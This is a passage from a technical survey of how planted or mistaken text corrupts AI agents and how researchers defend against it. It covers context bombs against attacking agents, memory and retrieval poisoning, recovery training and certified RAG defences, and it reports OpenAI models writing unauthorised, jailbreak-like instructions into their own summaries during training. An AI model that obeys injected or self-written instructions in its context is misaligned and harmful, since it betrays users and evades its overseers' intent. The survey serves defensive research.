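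Bad instructions in an agent's summaries can come from the model itself as well as from outside attackers. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had written unauthorised instructions into their summaries during reinforcement learning. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 27 summaries resembling jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety rules) in one training run of an unreleased model. At least one of the unauthorised instructions changed later behaviour.

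Ordinary mistakes can persist in the same way. In 2025 an independent developer had Gemini 2.5 Pro play *Pokémon Blue*, and Google described the playthrough in its technical report on Gemini 2.5. The agent kept a summary of its progress and a list of goals. False statements about the state of the game sometimes got into both, which Google calls "context poisoning". These errors could take a very long time to undo, and meanwhile the agent pursued impossible or irrelevant goals.

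For instance, the agent spent many hours looking for tea to give to a guard. A later remake of the game requires the tea, but the original doesn't contain it. The false belief came from the model's training, and the list of goals kept bringing it back. Google also attributes some of these fixations to a second Gemini instance that was meant to guide the agent.

The Pokémon case is an anecdote, with no paired run in which someone removed the false goal at the same moment. It resembles Serval's ledger, where a wrong count persisted until a reminder gave the true count. A game provides plenty of feedback about what is true, such as a guard who won't let the player pass. But failing to find an item doesn't prove that it doesn't exist, so an agent can keep pursuing this kind of false goal after many failed attempts.

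### Misleading an attacking agent

Defenders can also plant misleading text to stop or delay agents that break into computer systems. In July 2026 the security company Tracebit published a technique it calls a context bomb. The defender plants a short text next to a decoy password or key. The text contains a request that the model is trained to refuse for safety reasons, and an attacking agent that reads it tends to refuse and stop.

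Tracebit's *Context bombs* reports that one such text cut complete takeovers of a cloud account from 36% of runs to 1% across five models and 152 attacks. Claude Opus 4.8 gained full control in 93% of runs without the text and in none with it. Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injections for Defense* (2026) points out that the technique works only on agents with guardrails, so it would not stop an attacker who runs a model without safety training.

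In October, Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* extended the term "context bomb" to nine kinds of trap that don't rely on refusals. These traps waste the agent's time, send it after false leads or get it to reveal what it is doing. One decoy service returned the same six fragments across hundreds of pages. Another trap was a fake security report that labelled the real targets as decoys.

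Tracebit tested the traps on seven models in a simulated company on Amazon's cloud service, with a limit of two hours per run. It says it usually runs each technique ten times on each model, starting each run in a clean copy of the environment. A control group uses the same model, prompt and time limit. This design is better than that of most security demonstrations, because an attack can also fail by chance or because the task is hard.

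The fake report had the clearest lasting effect. Some agents treated it as real and stopped early, leaving targets they could have exploited. As a result, Kimi, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Cyber reached fewer of their objectives, but OpenAI's Astra reached its objectives sooner with the report than without it. With all nine traps in place, Astra still completed some objectives, but fewer than half as many as usual, and it took nearly nine times as long.

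*‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* (Townsend, 2026) reports that attack success fell by up to 91% and the cost of a successful attack rose 23-fold. The 91% is a maximum, so the typical reduction was smaller. The 23-fold increase is large partly because Tracebit divides all the money spent on the models, including in failed runs, by the number of objectives reached. For example, if each run cost five times as much and reached a quarter as many objectives, the cost per objective would rise 20-fold.

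Slower attacks give defenders time to respond. But under the two-hour limit, an attack that was only delayed can count as a failure, even though a patient attacker might have succeeded later. The average time to a first objective can instead understate the delay, because it leaves out runs that never reached one. A trap that stops the slowest attacks can therefore make the remaining ones look faster. Tracebit also sells decoys of this kind.

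### Clipping, labels, review and reset

General defences against injected commands also apply to agents with memory, but some measures are specific to memory. The simplest is to clip old text. Clipping can remove an injection before it influences anything, but it doesn't affect a false note already saved to long-term storage. It can also remove text that would have corrected the agent. Kaplanski notes that a loop that forgets quickly should be harder to hijack but also harder to correct.

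Convective suggests reloading the original instructions after every summary, so that a summary can't change the task. It also recommends that notes contain only facts, not rules. This would block instructions in notes to change the agent's behaviour, but not the false travel provider, which an attacker can present as a fact.

Forcepoint proposes storing each memory with a record of where it came from, what kind of source that was and whether the user confirmed it. According to TechRadar, each memory would also get a risk score. The score would rise if the text is written to shape future behaviour or mentions a company, contact or web domain that the agent hasn't seen before. Payment instructions, bank details and security contacts would get extra weight whatever their source. If a new memory contradicts an old one, the software would hold the new one back until the user confirms it.

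The contradiction check would catch the false travel provider only if the agent already had the name of the real one. Labels are also easy to lose. A summary may combine the user's words with a sentence from a web page, and if it is labeled only as the agent's writing, the agent will treat the web page's sentence as its own. A safer rule would give every summary the label of its least trusted source, but on a long task nearly every summary would soon count as untrusted.

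A correct label helps only if the agent or the software acts on it. TechRadar objects that agents treat retrieved memories as their own experience, so scoring makes poisoning harder but doesn't change what happens once a false memory passes.

Users can check an assistant's memory settings for false entries, and TechRadar recommends doing so, but it concedes that many never will. Those who do check may miss a false entry because it looks reasonable. For example, someone who has never needed an emergency booking provider won't know that the saved name is wrong.

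A reset deletes all the stored notes, good and bad, but doesn't undo actions the agent took because of them. Pakhomov and colleagues' experiments showed that a clean history can be dangerous when the error remains in the agent's environment. The false note can also come back if the agent reads the same page again. With provenance records, the software could delete only the notes that came from the bad page and any summaries written while those notes were in the context.

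## Training models to recover from corrupted reasoning

Deleting or correcting bad text works only if a person or a program can find it. Training can instead make a model more likely to reach the right answer while the bad text remains in its context. Cheng and colleagues did this mainly with supervised fine-tuning. Several other methods from 2026 use reinforcement learning. They start the model partway into faulty reasoning, let it continue, and reward it only for the result.

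### Safety training and the first few tokens

An earlier version of this idea comes from research on refusals. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with their base models. They gave both versions the same harmful answers and found that the KL divergence between the two versions' predictions was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, so safety training had mostly changed how an answer begins.

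Starting an answer with a short refusal phrase prevented most harmful responses, even in a model with no safety training. The Llama base model responded harmfully to 68.6% of a set of harmful requests. When the researchers started its answers with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. Safety-trained models, however, often continued with harmful text after a compliant opening. Standard training gives a model little practice at recovering from such an opening, because people don't write example answers that start out harmful and then refuse, and a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces a compliant opening itself.

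Qi and colleagues proposed training on such examples, which often made the models more resistant to common attacks. Later methods replaced imitation with reinforcement learning, first from a fixed collection of unsafe openings and then from the model's own unsafe reasoning, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Self-ReSET*. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that normally opens a model's turn into the middle of an answer and checks the model's hidden states there for signs of harm. The longer a harmful answer runs, the more clearly those states distinguish it from a harmless one.

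### One model in two roles

GASP, short for guided adversarial self-play, applies recovery training to mathematics. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, have one model play both a polluter, which plants errors, and a solver, which has to reach the right answer despite them. The procedure is:

1. Start with 7,500 competition problems and keep those that the model answers correctly in four attempts out of four.
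2. Sample a correct reasoning trace and cut it at the very start or after 25%, 50% or 75% of its length.
3. Take the next stretch of the trace, about 10% of the total, and have the polluter edit it so that it still reads naturally but contains a false mathematical statement.
4. Give the solver the problem, the trace up to the cut and the edited stretch, and let it continue.
5. Check the final answer. If it is right, the solver gets a reward of 1 and the polluter 0. If it is wrong, the rewards are the other way round.

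The solver and the polluter share the same weights and differ only in their prompts. Training alternates between five updates for the solver and five for the polluter, so the polluter has to keep finding errors that still mislead the solver. The solver's prompt includes no warning that the reasoning may contain a mistake.

Using only problems the model can already solve separates robustness from ability. If a model solves a problem four times in a row from a clean start and then fails after an edit, the edit is the likely cause. However, a problem that the model solves only 80% of the time still has a 41% chance of passing this filter. The model also gets little practice in recovering on problems at the limit of its ability.

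### When every attempt fails

GASP updates the model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same prompt. If $G$ attempts get rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$ with mean $\bar{R}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_R$, each attempt's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

Training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those in the other attempts. If 8 of 64 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If all 64 fail, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that group. With a recovery rate of $p$, the chance of at least one success in $G$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^G$, which is only 6% for $p = 0.1\%$ and $G = 64$.

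Li and colleagues therefore add "repair guidance." The model receives the original and edited passages side by side and writes a correction of one to four sentences. Training then makes the model more likely to produce that correction when the context contains the edited passage but not the original.

They also tried corrections written by GPT-5, which helped much less. Their explanation is that if $w$ is the correction and $s$ the corrupted context, one small training step improves the expected reward by roughly

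$$\Delta J \propto \pi(w \mid s)\, \|\nabla \log \pi(w \mid s)\|^2$$

where $\pi(w \mid s)$ is the probability that the model already gives the correction, and the second factor is the squared size of the gradient. The model's own wording is more probable to begin with, so it should teach more per step. This assumes gradients of similar size for both kinds of correction, but improbable text usually produces larger ones. The experiment is better evidence than the formula.

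Successes may also be less scarce than the paper suggests. Before training, the models recovered in 12–15% of test cases. If every corrupted problem had a 12% chance of recovery, practically every group of 64 would contain a success. Successes could still be scarce if failures cluster on certain problems, or if the training problems are harder than the test ones.

### Gains on corrupted and clean problems

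For the main test, GPT-5 edited the reasoning on GSM8K problems that the model had solved four times out of four. The last column gives accuracy on GSM8K without any corruption:

| Model | Corrupted, before training | Self-play, no guidance | Self-play, GPT-5's corrections | GASP | Clean, before → after GASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen trained on R1, 1.5 billion | 12.4% | 34.4% | 52.7% | 95.6% | 58.7% → 70.3% |
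| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion | 14.3% | 36.7% | 56.0% | 98.6% | 67.9% → 72.4% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 13.8% | 40.5% | 61.4% | 98.2% | 77.2% → 82.9% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 14.7% | 44.4% | 66.9% | 98.7% | 84.9% → 93.7% |

These gains are very large, but the starting scores seem suspiciously low. In von Recum and colleagues' experiment, the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached the right answer 81.6% of the time after a false step, even though the problems were harder. GASP's edits are longer and were written under instructions to mislead, which may explain part of the difference.

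Another possible cause is the length limit. GASP's training capped each output at 1,024 tokens, and reasoning models often need more than that to recheck their work. If the tests used the same cap, many of the early failures may have been unfinished answers. Training could then have raised scores both with and without corruption by teaching the models to finish within the limit.

The baselines for reworded questions also look odd. Before training, DeepScaleR scored 25.6% on reworded GSM8K questions whose originals it solved reliably, but 39.2% on the full set, which should be harder. GASP probably does improve recovery, since the methods rank in the same order for all four models, but the size of the improvement is far less certain.

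### Whether stronger reasoners are easier to mislead

Li and colleagues write that this weakness can get worse as models get stronger, but they take the claim from earlier work. Their own untrained models show almost no trend, with recovery rates of 12.4% for the weakest and 14.7% for the strongest.

The earlier work, *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025), tested 15 open models by interrupting a correct reasoning trace with the beginning of the model's own reasoning about a different problem. On mathematics problems that all 15 models could solve, AM-Thinking-32B, the best performer on ordinary benchmarks, recovered only 33.4% of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B, one of the weaker models, recovered 98.4%.

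That contrast is not typical. The six weakest models recovered 84% of the time on average, and the nine stronger ones 69%. Two models, AM-Thinking-32B and LIMO-32B (29.3%), account for most of this gap. Without them, the stronger group averages 79%. The coding results fit the claim better, with the six strongest models recovering 51% of the time and the other eight 65%. So a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee recovery, but the evidence that strength itself makes models easier to mislead is modest. That evidence also concerns only unrelated reasoning. In von Recum and colleagues' tests, larger models tended to recover better from false steps.

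Li and Goyal's training experiments are more useful for anyone building a model. Students inherited their teacher's poor recovery even when they trained only on the teacher's correct traces. Reinforcement learning continued to improve recovery after supervised fine-tuning had levelled off. (*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) also finds reinforcement learning the more robust of the two, but there the errors are in the training data, not the context.)

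### Wrong beginnings from a weaker model

Three methods published in May 2026 differ from GASP mainly in where the corruption comes from. *DenoiseRL* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) takes it from a weaker model. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model attempts each problem eight times, and the researchers keep its wrong solutions. The model being trained continues from the opening part of a wrong solution and gets a reward if it still reaches the right answer.

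The length of the borrowed beginning changes during training, separately for each problem. If $\rho$ is the share of the wrong solution that the model sees and $a$ is the share of its 16 attempts that succeed, then

$$\rho_{\text{new}} = \rho + 0.2\,(a - 0.75)$$

with $\rho$ kept between 0 and 0.5. If all 16 attempts succeed, the model sees five percentage points more of the wrong solution next time. If only half succeed, it sees five points less.

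Xu and colleagues tested the trained models on five sets of reasoning problems with no corruption. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model averaged 42.2% after recovery training and 39.6% after ordinary GRPO. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 44.9% and 43.0%, respectively. Training on correct beginnings from the same weak model did worse than ordinary GRPO, averaging 36.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 39.6% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

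Much of this small gain seems to come from adjusting the difficulty. When the smaller model always saw a fixed 20% of the wrong solution, it averaged about 40.1%, half a point above ordinary GRPO. The source of the errors also mattered. Even with adjustable length, random tokens gave 40.5% and the model's own old mistakes 40.7%. The model's own mistakes did more harm at first but soon lost their effect, while the weak model's mistakes were harder to overcome late in training.

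DenoiseRL's answers were also 1.89 times as long as ordinary GRPO's during training. The main tests contain no corrupted text, so they show better problem-solving but don't measure recovery.

### Misleading hints from the same model

Seirênes, whose distractors also misled larger commercial models, leaves the reasoning trace alone and adds a misleading hint to the question. Zhang and colleagues have one model solve each problem eight times without a hint, write two hints, and solve the problem eight more times with each. A solution earns a reward if its answer is correct. A hint $h$ for question $q$ earns the drop in the success rate:

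$$R(h) = p(q) - p(q, h)$$

If the model succeeds seven times out of eight without the hint and three times out of eight with it, the hint earns a reward of 0.5. If the model always fails without a hint, no hint can earn a positive reward. Seirênes therefore favours solvable problems through its reward, whereas GASP selects them beforehand. Most of the successful hints were arguments that started with a valid step and then made an unjustified leap.

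Seirênes raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 47.8% to 58.0% on seven mathematics tests without hints, the 10.2-point gain quoted in its abstract. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same budget is a fairer baseline than the starting model. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, reached 52.1%, and another variant reached 53.7%. Seirênes beat DAPO by 5.5 points on a 7-billion-parameter model and by 3.8 on one with 30 billion.

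Hints written in advance helped less, even when Gemini 3 Flash wrote them. The model's own prewritten hints lowered its score by more than five points in 8.7% of steps in the first half of training and 3.9% in the second. With new hints at every step, the share of such steps rose slightly, from 18.4% to 20.4%.

### The model's own unsafe reasoning

Self-ReSET trains a model to recover when its own reasoning becomes unsafe. A separate guard model reads the reasoning as the model writes it and marks where it becomes unsafe. The software cuts the trace at that point and stores it, and the model continues from it in a later training round. The model gets a reward for a safe answer to a harmful request and for a helpful answer to a harmless one, so it can't succeed by refusing everything. The store has a limited size and drops the oldest traces first, because the model's typical failures change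 as it learns.

Zhang and colleagues compared Self-ReSET with four alternatives. STAR-1 and SafeChain are supervised methods that imitate examples of safe reasoning. DAPO here means the same reinforcement learning without the restarts, and RECAP restarts from a fixed set of flawed reasoning. The table gives the share of safe responses on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests:

| Model | Untrained | SafeChain | STAR-1 | DAPO | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
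|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen trained on R1, 7 billion | 48.1% | 59.6% | 75.0% | 70.5% | 74.9% | 91.3% |
| Llama trained on R1, 8 billion | 48.8% | 64.0% | 84.0% | 87.8% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 56.0% | 66.8% | 75.0% | 82.8% | 80.2% | 95.1% |

The advantage over RECAP is large for both Qwen models and small for Llama. It did not come from refusing more often, since the trained models still answered 96–98% of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Their scores on AIME 2024 did not fall.

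### Errors of an unfamiliar kind

GASP's gains from training on errors that the model wrote itself carried over to errors written by GPT-5. On the full GSM8K set with GPT-5's errors, the smallest model scored 78.5% after training against its own polluter and 74.2% after training against GPT-5. It scored only 30.8% when its own polluter was frozen in its untrained state. GPT-5 did not learn during training either, so a good supply of errors seems to matter more than a polluter that adapts. But in all these cases the test errors were edits of the same sort, placed at the same points in a trace.

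Li and colleagues also tested natural mistakes by showing each model its own wrong solutions to GSM8K problems and asking it to revise them. After GASP, the models corrected only 6–11% of these solutions, up from 0–4%. A low rate is unsurprising because these are the hardest questions for the trained model, but it is far below the recovery rate of more than 95% on planted errors. Phan and colleagues found a similar gap in models without such training.

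Training directly on natural mistakes looks more promising. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) took problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts. They collected one failed attempt at each problem and trained the model to solve the problem from partway through that attempt. They then tested how well models recovered when made to continue from the first 30% of their own wrong solutions to 131 test problems. This lowered the original model's accuracy by 12.0 points and the trained model's by 6.5. A third model, trained on new problems of medium difficulty, lost 16.9 points even though its overall accuracy was about the same as the failure-trained model's, so the better recovery was not just a by-product of higher accuracy.

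Results for other kinds of distraction are mixed. Seirênes reduced the harm from distractors in general-knowledge questions from 9.4 to 4.9 points and in elementary science questions from 19.0 to 16.2. Irrelevant sentences in school mathematics problems lowered scores by about 3 points both before and after training. These comparisons do not include a model trained with DAPO alone, so ordinary reinforcement learning may account for some of the improvement.

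Self-ReSET did worst on H-CoT, an attack that disguises unsafe reasoning as a harmless continuation of the model's own. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model responded safely in 23.5% of cases and the Llama model in 37%. These rates are well above RECAP's 2% and 10.5%, but the attack still succeeded most of the time.

### Adaptive attackers and long tasks

An adaptive attacker can study the trained model and search for whatever still works. GASP and Seirênes train against such an opponent, but neither paper's main robustness tests include one. GASP tests with errors from GPT-5 and doesn't search for the ones that work best on the trained model. Self-ReSET tests with existing collections of attacks. The most relevant evidence is the training record of Seirênes, in which new hints remained effective to the end. In a run about three times as long, with a different model, the solver still did worse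 with hints than without them, so continued practice against an adapting opponent, even one that was only a copy of the model itself, had not made it immune.

DenoiseRL includes the only test on agent tasks. Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on ALFWorld's household tasks, starting each attempt with a few actions chosen by a weaker model. The trained model completed 88.1% of tasks in unfamiliar surroundings, compared with 79.9% after ordinary GRPO. In familiar surroundings, the rates were 96.3% and 80.7%.

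This suggests that the benefit isn't confined to mathematics. However, training episodes lasted at most 50 steps, and the tests used the same six types of task as the training. The evaluation did not include a bad action or a false note planted partway through, so it didn't test whether the model would recover from one after hundreds of steps.

### Making use of correct context

Kim and colleagues also tested whether their trained model still made use of good reasoning. They gave each model the first 30% of a correct solution as well as a wrong one:

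| Beginning in the context | Original model | Trained on failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 53.4% |
| Wrong | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| Correct | 70.3% | 65.5% |

They call the trade-off mild, but the trained model scores 4.8 points lower than the original when given a correct beginning. When given a wrong one, it scores 8.6 points higher. On these figures, training raises the average score if more than about 36% of the beginnings are wrong. That threshold is lower than for Cheng and colleagues' fine-tuning, which needed at least half the drafts to be wrong, though the two experiments used different models and problems.

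The GASP, DenoiseRL and Seirênes papers report no such test of their trained models. Models also may not use correct context well to begin with. Li and Goyal gave each of ten models the start of a stronger model's correct reasoning on mathematics problems that it could rarely or never solve alone. No model solved more than 9.2% of the problems common to all ten.

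## Keeping untrusted documents from steering an answer

A model trained to recover from bad text still has that text in its context at every token. Systems that answer from searched documents can instead limit how much any one document contributes. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds documents related to a question, and the model answers from them. The software normally joins the documents into one prompt, so a hostile document can affect both the answer and how the model reads the other documents. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, measured the effect on short biographies. When one of the ten documents contained an injected command, every biography that Mistral 7B wrote included the attacker's sentence.

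Input filters can remove some hostile documents in advance, but Xiang and colleagues wanted a defence that still works when one gets through.

### One vote per document

Their method, RobustRAG, has the model read each document separately and then combines the results. The version suited to long answers works like this:

1. Pair the question with each document on its own. Drop any document for which the model is at least 99% likely to answer "I don't know".
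2. Compute one next-token distribution for each remaining document, using the question, that document and the answer so far.
3. Add the distributions together, token by token.
4. If the leading token's total beats the runner-up's by more than a threshold $\eta$, write the leading token. Otherwise, write the token that the model would choose with no documents at all.
5. Add the chosen token to the answer and return to step 2.

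A hostile document can add at most 1 to the total for the token it favours, however long or persuasive it is, because no probability can exceed 1. It also can't change the distributions from the other documents, because the model reads each document separately.

This version needs the model's token probabilities, but another version works with any model. The model writes a separate answer from each document, the software counts how many answers contain each keyword, and the model writes the final answer from the frequent keywords alone. That works for a name or a date but loses a lot of detail in longer text.

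### Nine honest documents and one hostile one

Suppose nine honest documents each give token A a probability of 0.7 and token B 0.2, while one hostile document gives A 0 and B 1. Averaged over the ten documents, A gets 0.63 and B gets 0.28, a gap of 0.35. If the tenth document had been like the others, the gap would have been 0.5. Changing one document in ten can move the gap by at most 0.2, which happens only if that document switches from giving A a probability of 1 to giving B a probability of 1, so the hostile document cannot put B ahead of A.

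The software writes A, and all ten readings continue from the same clean prefix. At the next token, the hostile document again has only one limited vote, and the prefix contains no earlier error that would add to its influence.

RobustRAG adds the probabilities instead of averaging them, and its certificate starts from the honest documents alone, since the attacker can't alter those. Let $\delta$ be the gap between the honest totals of the top two tokens and $k'$ the number of hostile documents. Xiang and colleagues prove the following:

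| Honest gap | Token that the software writes |
|---|---|
| $\delta > \eta + k'$ | Always the honest documents' leading token |
| $\lvert \eta - k' \rvert < \delta \le \eta + k'$ | The leading token or the model's own token |
| $0 < \delta \le \eta - k'$ | Always the model's own token |
| Any other case | No guarantee |

In the example, the honest totals are 6.3 and 1.8, so $\delta$ is 4.5. With one hostile document and $\eta = 0$, the setting for short answers, $\delta$ exceeds the required 1, so the certificate guarantees A. Long answers use $\eta = 1$ or $\eta = 4$. The certificate still guarantees A at $\eta = 1$, but at $\eta = 4$ the requirement rises to 5 and the example falls into the second row. The hostile document cuts the gap to 3.5, below the threshold, so the software writes the model's own token. The attacker can block A at this setting but can't get B written unless the model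 would have chosen B without any documents.

### From one token to a whole biography

A long answer needs more than one guaranteed token, because each token changes the prefix for the rest. Wherever the second row applies, the attacker can choose between two continuations, so the certificate treats both as branches of a tree and repeats the analysis along each. Ten such choices can produce 1,024 different answers. If every branch reaches the end without a "no guarantee" case, the tree contains every answer that any attacker could cause, and the guaranteed score is that of the worst answer.

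A threshold $\eta$ above zero makes this possible. When $\eta$ is at least $k'$, the last row applies only to an exact tie, so hostile documents can't force the model to output a token of their own. At most, they can make it rely on its memory, which is often harmless in the middle of a sentence, where grammar mostly determines the next word.

Xiang and colleagues tested this on 50 biographies, using ten documents of which one could be hostile. GPT-3.5 scored each biography from 0 to 100 against a reference text:

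| | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 59.4 | 19.6 |
| Ten documents together, no attack | 78.4 | 71.8 |
| RobustRAG, $\eta = 1$, no attack | 71.2 | 70.6 |
| RobustRAG, $\eta = 1$, guaranteed | 45.6 | 38.8 |
| RobustRAG, $\eta = 4$, no attack | 63.4 | 62.4 |
| RobustRAG, $\eta = 4$, guaranteed | 51.2 | 41.6 |

The guarantee is clearly useful for Llama 2, which has little information about these people without documents. It is less useful for Mistral, which scored 59.4 without reading any documents, and so with no exposure to hostile ones. That is more than RobustRAG guarantees at either setting. Mistral also got 30% of its short answers right without documents on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, where RobustRAG guaranteed at most 29%.

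The reason to use RobustRAG with Mistral is therefore its performance under actual attacks, which were not the worst possible ones. At $\eta = 1$, none of its biographies contained the attacker's text, and they scored 69.8 with an injected command and 71.0 with a false document, compared with 29.0 and 56.0 for the undefended system.

The guaranteed scores for $\eta = 1$ are also estimates. Some trees had more than a thousand possible answers, so the researchers scored a random sample of 100, and the worst answer in that sample can be better than the worst possible answer.

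The certificate assumes greedy decoding and a known limit on the number of hostile documents. Computing it requires a reference answer and a set of documents known to be honest, so it can measure how the defence performs on a test set but not whether a particular answer to a user is safe. The main results also assume that the attacker adds a document, which displaces the lowest-ranked one. If the attacker can instead rewrite any one of the ten documents, guaranteed accuracy for Mistral's short answers falls from 37% to 23% on questions about recent news and from 29% to 13% on Natural Questions.

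When there was no attack, reading documents separately lowered Mistral's accuracy on the news questions by seven points from 69%. Putting the documents in groups of three removed that loss but weakened the guarantee, because one malicious document then corrupts its whole group. Generating a biography took 9.6 seconds instead of 7.7, a modest increase because each reading covers only one short document.

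### Close votes, scarce evidence and several hostile documents

The example depends on A's wide lead over B. If each of the nine honest documents gave A 0.45 and B 0.40, the totals would be 4.05 and 3.60. One hostile document would raise B to 4.60, and with $\eta = 0$ the software would write B. With $\eta = 1$ it would fall back on the model's memory. If the token is part of a date or a name, that memory may well be wrong, since Mistral could answer only 8% of the news questions without documents.

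Hostile documents can also change the answer when they are in the minority. In the original example, each honest document adds 0.5 to A's lead over B, while each hostile one subtracts 1. With six honest documents and four hostile ones, B totals 5.2 and A totals 4.2.

The vote is closer still when few documents are relevant. If only two of the nine honest documents contain the answer and the software drops the other seven, the honest totals are 1.4 and 0.4, and one hostile document produces a tie. The margin therefore depends on how many documents contain the answer, which a system's operator may not know.

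Questions that require combining documents are a harder problem. Suppose one document names the director of a film and another gives that director's birthplace. A model that reads only one of them can't tell where the film's director was born, so neither document yields a vote for the right answer. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldRAG*, retested RobustRAG on HotpotQA, which has questions of this type. Even with no attack, the defence lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 81% to 43%. The model scored 82% with no documents, so it would have done much better on these questions without either the search or the defence. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, found a smaller drop on the same dataset with weaker models. The keyword version of RobustRAG lowered Vicuna 7B's accuracy from 55% to 44% and didn't lower Mistral 7B's.

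A different way of combining separate readings fixes this problem but gives up the protection. *Parallel Context-of-Experts Decoding for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Corallo and Papotti, 2026) describes a method that takes each token from whichever document gives it the highest score, after adjusting for the document's relevance and for what the model would have predicted without the document. Every reading continues from the same partial answer, so the answer can take the director's name from one document and then the birthplace from another. On HotpotQA, a Mistral model scored 65–66% this way and 64% with all the documents in one prompt. But in the worked example, the method would probably choose B immediately, because the model is completely confident in B when it reads the hostile document. Combining facts sometimes requires one document to decide a token alone, which RobustRAG prevents.

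Later attacks also show the certificate's limits. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) tested single poisoned documents against a defence built on RobustRAG's design. Once the search had retrieved the document, the attack succeeded in 43% of cases on Natural Questions, 39% on HotpotQA and 20% on MS MARCO, another set of search queries. This is consistent with the proof, because Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct short answer for only 26–38% of questions.

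### Choosing documents that agree

Several successors have the model read each document separately to decide which to trust, and then read the trusted ones together. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana et al., 2025) gets an answer from each document and uses a second model to check every pair of answers for contradictions. It then keeps the largest set of documents in which no two contradict each other. If sets tie in size, it picks the one with the higher-ranked documents, on the grounds that an attacker finds it harder to reach the top of the search results.

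This method preserves much more of a long answer. With no attack, GPT-4o mini's biographies scored 80.1 with this method, 81.0 with no defence and 61.2 with RobustRAG's keyword version. When the lowest-ranked of ten documents contained an injected command, they scored 79.0 with this method, 9.8 with no defence and 61.4 with RobustRAG's keyword version. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RobustRAG because it omits the token-by-token version, which Xiang and colleagues had found better for biographies.

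However, the guarantee is weaker. Shen and colleagues prove that the chosen set is very likely to be free of hostile documents if at most a fifth of the documents are hostile, there are many documents, and the contradiction checker rarely makes mistakes. With nine honest documents, the checker's rate of wrongly reporting a contradiction between two of them must be below 5.6%. With 40, it must be below 1.25%. So although the proof requires many documents, adding more means the checker must be more accurate. The checker used in the experiments is about 91% accurate on ordinary sentence pairs and 70% accurate on deliberately difficult ones. Those figures also reflect other kinds of mistakes, but they suggest that the conditions may not hold in practice.

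PRA-RAG takes many small groups of documents, represents each group as a point in an embedding space and picks a group near the centre of the majority. With groups of three drawn from eight documents, the method's condition holds with one hostile document but not with two. Attacks succeeded at most 9% of the time, and answers took about 6 seconds, compared with 26 to 27 for RobustRAG's keyword version.

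PRA-RAG's certificate bounds how far an attack can move the combined embedding, which doesn't establish that the answer is right. The bound is also very loose. Tan and colleagues measure the movement as an angle, and their average bounds under attack range from about 48 to 134 degrees. At 90 degrees, two embeddings have no similarity by this measure. The low attack success rates are therefore much better evidence for the method than the proof.

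Other filters make opposite assumptions about how poisoned documents look. *RAGSentinel* (2026) removes outliers, which works if most documents are clean and the attacker has no access to the model that computes the embeddings. *GuardRAG* (2026) looks for suspicious clusters, because coordinated false documents tend to resemble each other. It works less well when the search retrieves only a few poisoned documents, and it may discard clean ones that agree closely. An attacker who knows which filter is in use can adjust the number of poisoned documents accordingly.

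When hostile documents fill the whole search result, no vote among them can help. Wei and colleagues added one to five poisoned documents per question to a collection from which the search retrieved five. Against RobustRAG with an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the attack success rate on HotpotQA rose from 22% with one poisoned document to 84% with five. Their own defence gets a candidate answer from each document, searches again for evidence on each candidate, leaves out the original documents, and compares the new evidence with what the model already knows. With five poisoned documents per question, it answered correctly far more often than RobustRAG or a system with no defence:

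| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents at all | 56% | 81% | 82% |
| Five poisoned documents, no defence | 10% | 30% | 36% |
| Five poisoned documents, RobustRAG | 12% | 29% | 35% |
| Five poisoned documents, ShieldRAG | 57% | 77% | 80% |

TrustRAG, an earlier defence, removes clusters of very similar documents and checks the rest against the model's own knowledge. It came much closer, with 45%, 68% and 75%.

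Under heavy attack, ShieldRAG performs about as well as the model does without documents, so it may be recovering mainly by relying on the model's memory. The datasets are old, and the model can already answer most of the questions in them. A better test would use questions that the model can't answer without a search, since answering those is the main reason to use RAG.

### Training a model to separate data from instructions

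Reading documents separately limits the effect of all hostile text, whereas other defences deal only with commands. For these defences, the developer marks which parts of the context are instructions and which are data, then trains the model to obey only the instructions.

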